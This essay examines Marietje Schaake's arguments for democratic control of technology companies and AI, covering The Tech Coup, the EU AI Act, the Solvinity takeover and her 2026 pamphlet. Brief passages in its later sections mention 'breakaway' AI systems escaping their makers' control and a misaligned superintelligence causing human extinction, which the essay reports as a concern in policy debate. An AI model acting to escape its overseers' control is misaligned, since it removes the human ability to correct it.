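# Marietje Schaake on democratic control of Big Tech and frontier AI

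## Who Schaake is and what worries her about AI

Marietje Schaake, born in Leiden in 1978, is a Dutch former politician who writes about the power of technology companies over democratic states. She sat in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019 for the liberal party Democrats 66 (D66) and has since worked at Stanford University. Her book *The Tech Coup* (2024) argues that companies have gradually taken over functions that belong to elected governments. She extends the argument to artificial intelligence, where her main concern is who makes decisions about it and whether anyone outside the companies can check those decisions.

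### From the European Parliament to Stanford

Schaake entered Parliament at thirty, when few of her colleagues thought of technology as political. She told the Rockefeller Foundation in 2023 that many equated it with social media, which they saw as something for their children or grandchildren. By her account, the Arab Spring changed this. Protesters used Twitter and Facebook to organise and document abuses, but the same platforms were also used for surveillance and censorship.

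Much of her parliamentary work followed from that experience. She pressed for stricter export controls on surveillance technology through the EU's law on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In December 2012 Parliament adopted her report on digital freedom in EU foreign policy, and in April 2014 it backed her amendments on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center credited her with initiating the European net neutrality law when it announced her appointment. Surveillance exports and net neutrality both involve a company with technical power over other people's rights and a legislature that limits that power by law, a pattern that recurs in her writing on AI.

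Schaake became the Cyber Policy Center's international policy director after leaving Parliament in 2019. She joined the United Nations' advisory body on AI in 2023, and has also written a column for the *Financial Times*, advised the European commissioner Margrethe Vestager and helped draft the EU's Code of Practice for AI companies. She therefore writes about regulation partly as someone who has helped make it.

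Schaake is a non-resident fellow at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center and a fellow at its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, according to the university's own profile, Stanford FSI's *Marietje Schaake*. Other sources give different titles. *Scaling Laws*, a May 2026 podcast episode (Klonick, Frazier and Schaake, 2026), still introduced her as international policy director, and Carducci called her a professor in a 2026 newspaper interview, *From currency to defence, from rights to politics*. The university profile is the better authority, and she also signed a May 2025 paper for the Dutch Senate as "fellow".

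### What she means by a threat to democracy

Schaake gave the clearest early statement of her position in a Dutch conversation with the historian Maarten van Rossem, published in *AI bedreigt de democratie* ("AI threatens democracy") (Willemse, 2023). When he asked how bad things were, she said that one camp of experts warns of the end of humanity, while another wants to look first at what algorithms and mass data collection already do. Almost nobody, she said, thinks there is no reason to worry at all. When van Rossem pressed her for her own estimate, she placed herself outside the "alarmist school" and said her concern was AI's effect on democracy.

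In a *Financial Times* column of May 2023, reposted by Today in the Markets as *Regulating AI will put companies and governments at loggerheads*, Schaake observed that only the biggest companies have the data and computing power to develop AI, and that even a university as wealthy as Stanford cannot match the companies nearby. Outsiders therefore depend on those companies to learn how the systems behave. Politicians who know little about AI come under pressure to leave public tasks to the firms that understand it. Public bodies that outsource their work then lose the skills to judge what they have bought, which makes further outsourcing harder to refuse.

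The first step in the chain is weaker than it was. In FARSIGHT's *The Tech Coup*, a 2025 interview that shares its title with her book, Schaake cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that others can build comparable models with fewer resources. She took this as good news for European entrepreneurs. The later steps still hold, because a cheaper model can be just as opaque to the people whose benefits or job applications it processes.

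In *Positie Paper Deskundigenbijeenkomst Big Tech en de Weerbaarheid van de Democratische Rechtsstaat*, her paper for the Dutch Senate, Schaake (2025) starts from the claim that digitalisation almost always means privatisation. Companies decide what people may say online, gather intelligence, and defend critical infrastructure that they have often built themselves. She also told Carducci that companies make decisions about offensive and defensive operations in conflicts with a digital component, which only states and their intelligence services used to make. She objects that commercial interests settle these matters while voters, courts and parliaments have no say, but she does not claim that the companies always decide badly.

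Her most concrete example comes from public services. Most democracies promise their citizens equal treatment in law, but people cannot tell whether a system has discriminated against them if nobody can see inside it. She told van Rossem that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, the state had trusted its algorithms more or less blindly. She added that politicians eventually face consequences for such failures and companies hardly ever do. The scandal supports her point about opacity, but it is poor evidence about corporate power. The tax authority was a public body running its own risk model, under ministers who answered to parliament, so the case shows that democratic institutions can fail to control even their own systems.

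Despite these concerns, Schaake does not oppose business or technology. She described herself to FARSIGHT as a liberal who thinks private companies should develop digital systems, and she compared them with makers of medicines, who work under rules set by others. She thinks the market has "overreached" and that governments can rebalance it.

### Extinction warnings and executives who ask for rules

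In 2023 several heads of AI companies publicly asked for regulation, and some warned that their products might endanger humanity. Schaake distrusted both messages. She explained why most fully in a second *Financial Times* column that year, reposted in Today in the Markets' *We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation*. She asked readers to imagine the chief executive of JPMorgan telling Congress that banks should write their own rules against money laundering because financial products are too complicated for lawmakers. Congress would laugh at him. She argued that the tobacco and oil industries had already shown that a business can neither set disinterested rules nor act as a check on its own power.

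Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has made the usual argument that only the companies understand the technology. Schaake answered that lawmakers regulate farming and the prescribing of medicine without being experts in either. If governments lack knowledge of AI, she argued, they should end the companies' monopoly on information so that independent researchers could supply the facts.

In the column, Schaake criticized a letter on extinction risk in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others ranked the danger from AI alongside that of nuclear war. She wrote that almost none of the signatories had changed what they were doing, although they were the people with the power to slow down or pause. She suggested that the letter might be meant to shape how legislators think about rules, and she cited critics who feared that attention to a distant catastrophe would crowd out work on present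 discrimination.

This is a fair test of sincerity, and the companies she had in mind did poorly on it, but it cannot show whether the warnings are true. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, signed the same letter. He had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers, as Schaake herself had reported in her May 2023 column, so commercial strategy does not explain why he signed. With van Rossem she was more careful and granted that the alarming claims come from serious people. She was troubled that nobody outside the companies could verify them.

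Schaake often cited Altman as an executive whose support for regulation should not be taken at face value. Days after welcoming rules before Congress, he threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe because of the AI Act, then dropped the threat and promised to open an office there. Schaake told the Rockefeller Foundation that such appeals were "calculated, and not necessarily genuine", and predicted that he would announce OpenAI's departure as soon as there was a tangible proposal. Her prediction was wrong. The law passed, and CFG's *AI Preparedness* lists OpenAI among the companies that signed the accompanying Code of Practice. Her argument that "regulation" means very little until somebody specifies its aims and how a regulator will enforce them has held up better.

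The OpenAI crisis of November 2023 gave Schaake a public example of a company failing to govern itself. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Altman without explaining why. Microsoft, the lead investor, and about 700 of the 770 employees pressed for his return, and within days he was back and several directors had left. In GZERO Media's *Like asking the butcher how to test his meat*, Schaake concluded that companies alone are neither legitimate nor well suited to govern powerful AI. The butcher is Altman, whom members of Congress had asked how to regulate his own industry. She also said that directors with a public-interest mandate should speak out if they were worried about new models. So she was ready to take a safety concern seriously when it came from the people meant to restrain the company, but she objected to a system in which they could lose a dispute over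 risk in private.

### Her statements of 2025 and 2026

Models have become far more capable since then, and her language about them has shifted a little. In 2023 she treated the executives' warnings mainly as a manoeuvre, but two years later, in FARSIGHT, she used them as a reason to legislate. She said few people dispute that increasingly sophisticated models carry a considerable risk, and she asked for rules covering discrimination and disinformation as well as "long-term risks like breakaway AI systems", meaning systems that escape their makers' control. She had declined to emphasise that scenario before.

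The change has not displaced her main theme. Her Senate paper of the same year concerns Europe's dependence on American suppliers and does not discuss runaway systems. When Carducci asked her in 2026 whether AI is a weapon against democratic institutions or a defence for them, she replied that it can be both, depending on design, incentives, data, use and "who is in control". Ortega (2026) took his November headline from her, *La IA pone en riesgo las democracias tal y como las conocemos* ("AI puts democracies as we know them at risk"). The subtitle of her latest book, *De Machtscode* ("The Power Code", 2026), refers to a hidden struggle of interests behind AI that threatens democracy. In *De machtscode*, an announcement of an evening about the book, Brandenburg - van de Ven (2026) promised that the audience would learn who pulls the strings, whether they believed that AI would save the world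 or destroy it. The wording is the organisers', but it matches the order of her priorities.

### Dangers that do not depend on who is in charge

People who fear a loss of control over AI can accept everything Schaake says about corporate power and still think she has put the lesser problem first. Her remedy assumes that companies control their systems, and that a state can therefore control the systems by controlling the companies. If a laboratory built a system more capable than its makers and failed to give it the goals they intended, it would be in the same position whether it was private or publicly owned with an elected supervisor. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) presents this pessimistic scenario from its proponents' perspective, as a concrete possibility of human extinction or subjugation that makes all other problems look small. The AI researcher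 David Krueger, in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, likewise regards superintelligent AI as more than another technological upheaval, and therefore considers the history of tobacco, banking or social media a weak guide to it.

Events in 2026 supported both sides. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, wrote that large-scale systemic risks had "unmistakably arrived". The hazard came from the model's abilities and would have existed under any owner. But a private company also decided who would receive the means of defence, and CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* reports that European institutions got neither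 access nor a briefing. CEPA blames European regulation and lack of expertise for that. Schaake's argument applies whoever is to blame, because European governments had no control over a decision that affected the continent's security.

She has not answered the objection at length. She comes closest in her remark about breakaway systems, which includes long-term dangers among the things that need rules but doesn't rank them against the rest. Her earlier interviews contain material for a better reply. Engineers inside the companies had told her that even they struggle to understand their products, and she concluded that outsiders must be able to probe the systems. A regulator needs that access both to detect discrimination and to find out whether a model is escaping control. She also remarked that executives could pause if they wished, which is something a legislature could compel them to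 do.

This reply has limits. Inspection can reveal that a model is unsafe without showing how to make it safe, and a pause in one jurisdiction does not bind developers in another. Legislation is also slow. Schaake herself made this point in May 2023, when she mocked a proposal to pause development for six months while lawmakers wrote the rules, because adopting and implementing an AI law takes years. If dangerous capabilities arrive faster than that, democratic control as she conceives it may come too late to address the risks that worry her critics most.

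### The AI Act and its terms

The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed law addressing these disputes, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Early drafts dealt with uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. In her May 2023 column, Schaake noted that this approach left out generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The final text filled the gap with separate duties for providers of the underlying models, and those duties began to apply in August 2025.

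The Act defines a **general-purpose AI model** as one general enough to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and to be built into many different products. Its provider, normally the company that developed it, must keep technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. These duties begin when the provider places the model on the European market, which CEPA saw as a reason for a company to withhold a model like Mythos from Europe.

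**Systemic risk** is a risk specific to the most capable of these models. It significantly affects the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it can spread at scale. The examples in the Act's preamble include failures of human control and threats to democratic values, so the term covers both Schaake's concern and her critics'. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

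To decide which models fall under these extra duties, the Act starts from the amount of computation used in training. It presumes that a model belongs in the group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. By this estimate a model with 100 billion parameters crosses the line at about 17 trillion tokens. The figure measures effort and only stands in for danger, so the law lets a provider argue that its model does not belong in the group, and lets the European Commission add models that fall below the line.

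A **code of practice** translates these general duties into specific steps. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, organised the drafting of the code published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties bind every provider. A company that signs can point to the code to show that it complies, and any other provider has to show this by other means.

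## The argument of The Tech Coup and the cases behind it

Schaake's concerns about AI follow from the broader theory in *The Tech Coup*. The title refers to the gradual shift of governing power to technology companies. She told Hendrix in *Resisting the Tech Coup* (2024) that she meant a whole ecosystem, including little-known makers of spyware and microchips as well as the big platforms. Even a small company belongs in it if its product gives buyers a power that only states used to have.

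### How governments become dependent

Schaake's theory starts from the claim that digitalisation usually means privatisation. On the podcast Computer Says Maybe, she said that companies had persuaded governments that they must not fall behind. Instead of hiring engineers, governments paid these companies to analyse government data and build the systems behind tax offices, hospitals and universities. She had argued in 2023 that outsourcing leads to more outsourcing because ministries lose their own expertise. Contractors make that expertise harder to rebuild by treating the data and code as their own property.

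Privately owned infrastructure adds to the dependence. Companies run much of what Schaake calls "the stack", the submarine cables, data centres and microchips beneath digital services. According to Kolbe-Guyot, in *Book Review*, they are therefore often the first to work out who launched a cyberattack, which leaves governments short of intelligence. Companies consider national security the state's job, but the state relies on them to build and secure its systems, so it is unclear who must answer for a failure.

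In the final stage, officials can no longer see or correct what companies do in the public's name. Schaake gave examples in Stanford HAI's interview *The Tech Coup* (2024). Journalists can request government records under freedom of information law, but a contractor holding them may have kept them badly or may refuse to release them as trade secrets. In many places the police are not allowed to hack a suspect's phone, so they hire a company to do it. The police example complicates her account, because the officials keep control and use the company to get around a legal limit on their own power.

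Schaake uses the Dutch tax authority as an example of a parliament losing practical power. The authority planned to replace its outdated computer systems within six years and missed the deadline. Parliament could still vote for changes to the tax system, but the authority could not carry them out. Schaake told Futurepolis, in *A complete(-ish) guide to keeping Big Tech in check*, that this was mostly not the companies' fault, because the government had trusted the technology blindly and neglected its own expertise. The example does not show that any company gained the power the state lost.

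In Chicago Booth Review's *Can Democracy Coexist with Big Tech?* (2024), the economist Luigi Zingales asked why anyone should expect elected governments to decide better than companies. He pointed to American presidents who had restricted stem-cell research. Schaake conceded that regulation does not guarantee good results, but said that citizens can reverse a bad rule democratically and have no comparable way to reverse a company's decision. This is the most defensible part of her theory because it applies even when companies behave well.

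### Lobbying, secrecy and talk of innovation

Schaake argues that legislatures let this happen for thirty years partly because of lobbying. The *Stanford Social Innovation Review* quotes her figure that 75 per cent of the lobbyists whom Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google hired in 2019 came from congressional offices, other government jobs or political campaigns. The companies also sponsor universities and think tanks, which shapes the advice politicians hear from people who are not lobbyists.

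Secrecy makes this influence stronger, because legislators have few other ways to learn what a company does. Some companies also deceive the authorities. In 2014, Uber created a program called Greyball that showed non-existent cars to people, including officials, who opened the app near police stations and the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator. Regulators who test an AI model face a similar risk if the company controls which version they see.

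Schaake thinks the companies' most successful tool is the way they frame the debate. They present governments as too incompetent to innovate and regulation as a threat to progress. She noticed that she had begun to open her own arguments by promising that she did not want to stifle innovation. To counter this framing, she told GZERO Media in *Is Silicon Valley eroding democracy?* that electric cars owed their development to sustainability goals. She also points out that Europe lacked a Silicon Valley long before it regulated technology.

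Robert Atkinson, who reviewed the book for the *New York Journal of Books*, complained that Schaake ignores European research showing that the EU's privacy law harmed start-ups. He discloses that the think tank he runs takes money from many of the companies she criticises, but his complaint still needs an answer. A few examples of helpful rules cannot show how much harm a particular law does. Schaake's better reply is that innovation is only one goal among several, and that a democracy may accept less of it to protect something else.

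AI does not fit this part of the theory neatly. Schaake wrote in the book that AI was emerging in a "regulatory vacuum", but the AI Act entered into force in the same month the Dutch edition appeared. She told GZERO Media that she had never seen governments respond to a technology so quickly. The companies' head start is easier to demonstrate. The leading AI developers already had data, talent, computing power and lobbying budgets built up under few rules, and governments turned to them for advice. In *Former European Parliament member and tech critic talks AI* (2024), she told Albergotti that a government asking companies what to do next illustrates the tech coup.

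### Spyware and facial recognition

The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, a program that can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. Its operator can read private files and switch on the microphone and camera. Intelligence services used to develop such tools themselves, under laws that in principle held them to account. NSO now develops the tool and chooses its customers, and governments have used it against dissidents.

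Schaake told Stanford HAI that anyone with enough money can buy Pegasus, whereas NSO says it sells only to government agencies. The difference affects what the case proves. Zingales objected that the buyer is the greater danger, because a state can imprison people and a company cannot. Schaake replied that she wants rules to bind governments as well as companies. That position is reasonable, but Pegasus has mainly given some governments more power over their citizens. NSO itself gained the narrower power to decide who gets the capability. Anthropic made the same kind of decision in 2026 when it chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview.

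Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them. It sells police forces software that matches a face against this collection. Police use it for the ordinary work of identifying suspects, but a private company built the database, and no legislature decided whose faces should be in it. Schaake sees the same pattern in AI development generally, where companies scrape data that people put online for other purposes and, in doing so, make decisions about everyone's privacy.

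Her evidence that facial recognition makes errors is weaker. She cites research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Atkinson points out that the researchers tested facial analysis, which guesses traits such as age or gender, rather than facial recognition, which identifies people. He adds that, according to US government tests, many recognition products now show no statistical bias. He is right about the distinction, but it barely weakens her main argument, because a more accurate system gives Clearview and its customers more power and the question of who authorised the database remains.

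### Satellites in Ukraine and data centres under other names

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Elon Musk's company SpaceX supplied its satellite internet service, Starlink, and the Ukrainian army came to rely on it. Musk later threatened to cut it off. He also refused a request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Unlike a manufacturer that has delivered shells, a service provider keeps control after the sale, so Musk could affect the course of a military operation although no voter or government had given him that role.

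AI developers have the same control over models that run on their servers, because they can restrict or withdraw a model while a ministry is using it. But states can regain some of this control. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, which replaced part of Musk's discretion with contractual obligations.

The data centre cases concern unequal access to information and expertise. In 2019 Google obtained tax cuts under a pseudonym for a large data centre in Texas. Residents learned that Google was the beneficiary only after lawmakers had approved the deal, according to GCN Press's *Should We Regulate Big Tech?*, which takes the case from the book. Schaake told Stanford HAI about similar disputes in the Netherlands, where part-time councillors had to decide on enormous data centres while facing the lawyers, accountants and publicity firms of billion-dollar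 companies. AI has made such decisions more frequent and more costly, because large models need a lot of electricity and cooling.

In these cases, elected officials still granted the permits and tax cuts, so no public function moved to a company. But the officials or their voters lacked the facts they needed to judge those decisions. That problem is easier to solve than the one in Ukraine. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, residents did learn that Meta was behind a planned data centre. Opponents of the project won the local elections in 2022, and Meta abandoned it.

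### What selected cases can establish

Schaake chose cases that illustrate her argument, which is a sound way to show that a mechanism exists. Musk's refusal over Crimea is enough to prove that a company can influence a war. But such cases cannot show how common this kind of dependence is. For that, she would need a broad sample of outsourced government work, including routine contracts that went well. She would also need figures over time on how much expertise governments keep, how often suppliers withhold information and how easily public bodies can replace those suppliers.

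The French company Safran supplied voting technology for Kenya's 2017 election. After the technology failed, Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the presidential result and ordered a new vote. Futurepolis presented the failure as proof that one company can become a single point of failure for democracy. The technology damaged public trust, as Schaake says, but a public institution corrected the outcome.

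The cases also do not settle whether states have lost power overall. Schaake argues that digitisation has strengthened authoritarian regimes. When Chicago Booth Review asked her about China, she rejected its system as a model but said it showed that states remain very powerful if they want to be. If she is right, democracies have mostly declined to use power they still hold.

Kolbe-Guyot warmly recommends the book but finds that Schaake occasionally blurs the distinction between technologies that are undemocratic by nature and companies that misuse acceptable ones. The distinction matters for AI because a better-governed company could build the same model without harm if the problem is how companies behave, but new rules of corporate conduct will not be enough if the problem is the model itself. Kolbe-Guyot also thinks the book jumps between topics and underplays the role of unregulated American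 capitalism. The *Stanford Social Innovation Review* complained that Schaake blames politicians and spares the voters who keep electing them.

### The dispute over the word "coup"

"Abdication", a word Schaake also uses, fits her account better than the "coup" of her title. A coup is normally a sudden and illegal seizure of power, whereas she describes a slow and mostly legal process in which governments willingly took part. She told Futurepolis that her book criticises democratic leaders at least as much as companies, which had simply taken the space that governments left them.

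Reijer Passchier, a Dutch professor of digitalisation and the democratic rule of law, accepts her term only in part. In Boom's *Snelheid is een wapen van Big Tech-bedrijven* (2025) ("Speed is a weapon of Big Tech companies"), he agreed that a tech coup is taking place but denied that states and the European Union are finished. Neither side fully controls the other, he said, and they need each other. The companies' great advantage is that they can move across borders and shift their profits, patents and data, so governments compete to offer them favourable conditions.

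Passchier's account explains how states can give way without being overthrown, and it is consistent with the Pentagon's contract and the Kenyan court. It is at least as pessimistic as Schaake's. He said that in modern history successive governments have never sustained their efforts against giant companies. After the United States broke up the telephone company AT&T, one of the pieces grew into a new giant. He also compared computer code to the architecture of a building, since people can choose to break a law but cannot walk through a wall where the designer left out the door.

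### Musk, Trump and the 2025 introduction

When the book first appeared, a journalist asked Schaake whether "coup" was an exaggeration. In her June 2025 introduction to the Dutch edition, *De tech coup* (2025), she writes that people now regularly ask her whether the word is strong enough. She gives particular weight to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Musk led under President Trump. She calls it a parallel power structure without an official mandate, transparency or accountability. It gave Musk, an AI entrepreneur, access to masses of sensitive data while he continued to run his companies. On Computer Says Maybe, she distinguished this "direct" coup from the systemic one her book describes.

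DOGE supports part of Schaake's thesis. Before the election, The Nerd Reich's *The 'Tech Coup' with Marietje Schaake* had warned that a post like the one Musk later held there could let him defund or punish the agencies that regulated his businesses. Kolbe-Guyot first thought that the executives who courted Trump were merely being opportunistic, which seemed to contradict the idea of a coup. She changed her mind once the unelected Musk could end spending programmes and push out civil servants through DOGE, and found "corporate coup" an exact description.

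But Musk's power came from the president. Trump created DOGE by executive order, so it did have an official mandate, though Congress hadn't voted for it. Musk left the government at the end of May 2025 and quarrelled publicly with Trump within days.

Schaake's introduction gives other examples of a government directing companies. Mark Zuckerberg promised to reverse Meta's policies on content moderation and diverse hiring after Trump threatened him with prison. The government asked the data company Palantir to link its records on Americans, and Palantir was already helping the immigration service find people living in the country illegally. Kolbe-Guyot had criticised the book for saying little about how Washington uses technology companies for domestic control and foreign influence, an omission that the events of 2025 made more serious.

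Trump received money and cooperation from the companies. Their leaders hoped for looser rules, and his administration backed large investments in infrastructure and more freedom for cryptocurrency. In a later English edition, which GCN Press quotes, Schaake calls this a "merger between American politics and narrow business interests". "Merger" is more accurate than "coup" because it does not imply that the companies had displaced the state.

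It also leaves her central concern intact. Schaake said on the podcast that she would fully accept the Trump administration using its majorities to pass laws, with the checks that involves. She objected that it had instead let companies decide how to reform the government. Citizens can lose sight of what officials and their contractors are doing even when the government firmly controls both.

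## What she wants governments to do

Schaake presents her remedies in the last two chapters of *The Tech Coup*, on reclaiming sovereignty and putting the public first. Many of them would hold technology companies to rules that already bind governments or other industries. She does not estimate what her remedies would cost. Interviewing her on the podcast *Capitalisn't*, Luigi Zingales credited her with saying openly that she leaves feasibility out of the book because considering it would rule out much of what she hopes for.

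### The remedies in the book

Schaake wants private companies that do public work to have the same transparency duties as public bodies. A contractor that runs a benefits system would have to answer information requests as the ministry would, and could no longer refuse them by claiming trade secrets. Legislatures could do this by amending freedom of information law. Contractors would probably raise their prices to cover the extra work, and some might stop bidding for sensitive contracts.

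Schaake also wants parliaments to employ independent technical experts, much as they already employ lawyers, because legislators who know little about technology depend on lobbyists. The *Stanford Social Innovation Review* recalls that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg had to explain to a US senator that social media platforms earn their money from advertisements. Employing experts is probably her cheapest proposal. The US Congress funded a body of such experts, the Office of Technology Assessment, for roughly $20 million a year until 1995. Zingales objects that companies can capture expert agencies more easily than they can capture angry parents. His objection is stronger against regulators than against advisers, because advisers don't make the decisions.

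Governments can also set conditions as customers. Schaake told FARSIGHT that public bodies are among technology companies' biggest clients and should demand systems that explain their decisions, do not discriminate and do not leak data. This would stop governments from becoming dependent on these companies through their own purchases, and a ministry or university could start with its next contract. The buyer would need staff who can write and check such conditions, and might have fewer suppliers to choose from.

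Schaake considers some products too dangerous to regulate through conditions alone. She said on *Capitalisn't* that governments should have controlled spyware much faster and more strictly. She told Carducci that they should restrict cryptocurrencies before the shadow economy around them becomes too large to control. National legislatures or the EU would have to act. A spyware ban would take away a tool that police and intelligence services now buy, so governments would have to restrict themselves as well as the manufacturers.

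Her last remedy is to enforce existing laws. She called enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, "deeply disappointing". Reijer Passchier, who testified with her before the Dutch Senate in May 2025, explained part of the problem when he said that a company can simply budget for a fine that arrives seven years after the offence (transcript, Eerste Kamer, *Verslag van een deskundigenbijeenkomst*, 2025). Schaake asked for regulators with more money, more knowledge and broader mandates. She said AI is especially hard to supervise because it keeps changing and gives each user different results.

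Enforcement also carries political risks. In her position paper for the same hearing, Schaake wrote that Meta wanted the EU punished for imposing a competition fine. Even a regulator with enough staff can hesitate if its government fears American tariffs.

### From regulating companies to replacing them

That fear helps explain why Schaake's emphasis changed in 2025. In the position paper, she describes a radical break in transatlantic relations and warns that Washington could use Europe's almost complete dependence on American technology as leverage, or even as a weapon. Better rules for American suppliers do not remove this danger, because the suppliers must also obey their own government.

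She told the senators that regulation can correct a market but do very little to build alternatives. She expected the EU to regulate much less over the following five years and concentrate on investment. She also thought that AI was the next wave of technology, and that if Europe did not choose another path now, it probably never would.

As an alternative, she supports the Eurostack, a proposal for independent European digital infrastructure, from chips and cloud services to software. In FARSIGHT she described a public version that would cover payments, healthcare and government administration. Private companies would develop the systems, and public authorities would steer them.

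Marleen Stikker of the Amsterdam research organisation Waag Futurelab told the senators that Europe's position is uneven. It has almost none of the raw materials for chips. It does have ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, but the US government limits what ASML may sell and to whom. Software is easier to replace. Stikker said the German government had taken large steps towards Nextcloud, an alternative to American office and storage services, but warned that IT departments trained on Microsoft products would call such a move impossible.

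As a more modest, practical first step, Schaake asked for a map of the Netherlands' dependence on technology companies. She said nobody could readily tell how much the country spends on cloud computing each year, or what its universities have agreed with these companies. She also proposed a national strategy for data centres, with common standards for electricity and water use, and closer European cooperation in screening foreign investments. Member states screen these investments separately, even though a company that buys a supplier in one country gains access to the whole single market.

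### Why storing data in Europe is not enough

American cloud companies have responded to European worries by offering "sovereign" services, which keep data in Europe and promise customers control over operations. In *Tech sovereignty should not be a subscription model*, a *Financial Times* column of 15 January, Schaake (2026) argued that these services do not solve the problem.

Suppose a Dutch ministry stores its files with an American company in a data centre near Amsterdam. European law applies to the files, but the company must also obey American courts. Under the Cloud Act of 2018, American authorities can order it to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets intelligence services compel American providers to help them monitor foreigners abroad. The company may then have to break either European or American law, even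 though the files are stored in the Netherlands.

Encryption offers partial protection. If the ministry encrypts its files and keeps the only key, the company cannot hand over readable copies. Schaake accepts that some systems keep everyone else out, but says organisations typically use them only for very sensitive data. A practical reason is that a service normally has to decrypt documents before it can search them or run an AI model on them. Encryption therefore protects an archive better than it protects the material people give a chatbot.

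It does not protect against a supplier that stops the service. Schaake cites Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost access to essential digital services and bank accounts after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft has denied that it suspended its services to the court itself. Still, the case shows that American sanctions can disrupt the work of an international institution in Europe. Her evidence on data access is thinner, because the column establishes that American authorities can legally demand European data but gives no example of them using the Cloud Act against a European government.

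Schaake wants governments to build sovereignty into their procurement contracts and the design of what they buy. She also looked to the EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act to set standards for which providers truly answer to European law. Those standards would need to cover more than a company's nationality, because a European provider that does business in the United States can also come under American jurisdiction.

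### How the Solvinity sale ended

A European supplier can also be sold. Schaake's main example is Solvinity, the Amsterdam company that runs the platform beneath DigiD, the login that millions of Dutch people use for their taxes, health insurance and pensions. The American IT company Kyndryl announced on 7 November 2025 that it would buy Solvinity, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). In her column, Schaake wrote that such a takeover can "instantly" change whether critical infrastructure is sovereign.

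The Dutch competition authority cleared the purchase in February 2026. According to Prompers and Coleman, lawyers at Linklaters, it ruled on antitrust grounds alone and noted that concerns about digital autonomy did not arise from a competition problem. This fits Schaake's earlier point to Zingales that antitrust law protects democracy only as a side effect. CSIS's *The Kyndryl-Solvinity Case* reports that a journalist and the foundation Privacy First went to court to oppose the purchase, and that parliament recommended taking DigiD away from Solvinity before the sale.

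On 25 May 2026 the government prohibited the purchase under its power to screen investments in telecommunications, as Jones Day's *Dutch Government Blocks U.S. Acquisition of Cloud Provider* (2026) explains. It had never before used that power to forbid a deal. Willemijn Aerdts, the junior minister for the digital economy and a member of Schaake's party, D66, made the decision. In its *Media statement* (2026), Kyndryl blamed the "politicization" of the process.

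Kyndryl has since given up the €100 million purchase, according to DutchNews' *US tech firm drops takeover bid for DigiD operator Solvinity* (2026), but Solvinity and its owners continued to fight the ban. In July a Rotterdam judge refused to suspend it but told Aerdts, who had until the end of September to rule on their objection, to consider a lighter measure. Techzine's *Kyndryl abandons Solvinity acquisition, but case not yet closed* reports that Kyndryl accepts the ban, so the remaining dispute matters more to Solvinity's owners than to DigiD users.

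The outcome supports Schaake's warning about takeovers but not the word "instantly", because the deal needed approval and the government stopped it with a power it already had. Solvinity is still foreign-owned, by the British private equity firm Vitruvian Partners. The next contract may change more than the ban did. The current one runs until August 2028, and the government will award the next one under procurement rules for defence and security. These rules allow it to turn away companies whose home country could legally compel them to hand over Dutch data. This is close to what Schaake asks of procurement, and it applies whoever owns Solvinity by then.

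### The AI proposals in De machtscode

Schaake applied the argument to AI in *De machtscode*, a 144-page pamphlet published on 17 April 2026. Its premise, according to the bookseller Hoeksteen Boekhandel, is that schools, armies and governments are adopting AI and giving away more democratic control with each step. Schaake wants the Netherlands and Europe to formulate a political response.

An advance reader of *De machtscode* summarised her recommendations in a review. Governments should set out the steps towards digital sovereignty and have AI tested before companies may sell it. They should ensure that AI treats people fairly, spread knowledge that a few companies now hold, and make enforcement more flexible. Europe should also build its own AI stack. Another reader, Jan Kamstra, stressed that she asks for national and European strategies because consumers cannot solve the problem through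 their individual choices.

Of Schaake's proposals, testing before release would change the most. The same advance reader contrasted medicines, which regulators check before patients receive them, with AI products, which companies often release first and evaluate later. Schaake had already defended the idea on *Capitalisn't* as the precautionary principle, which calls for more research before society accepts a poorly understood innovation. She added that nobody takes a carmaker's word that its airbags are safe. The AI Act makes providers of the most capable models assess the risks themselves but does not require a regulator's approval before release. A system like the one for medicines would need public testers who understand the models, and it would delay useful products along with dangerous ones. It would also do more than her other proposals to address fears of losing control of AI, since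 a dangerous model would fail the test regardless of who owned it.

Davy Buntinx agreed with the pamphlet's broad argument but found its proposals not quite concrete enough. Another reviewer, Alexander, also liked the pamphlet but was sceptical that governments could carry out its proposals. Schaake's earlier statements supply some of the missing detail, such as what regulators lack and how procurement could help, but not who would pay for a European AI stack.

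### Innovation and the cost of caution

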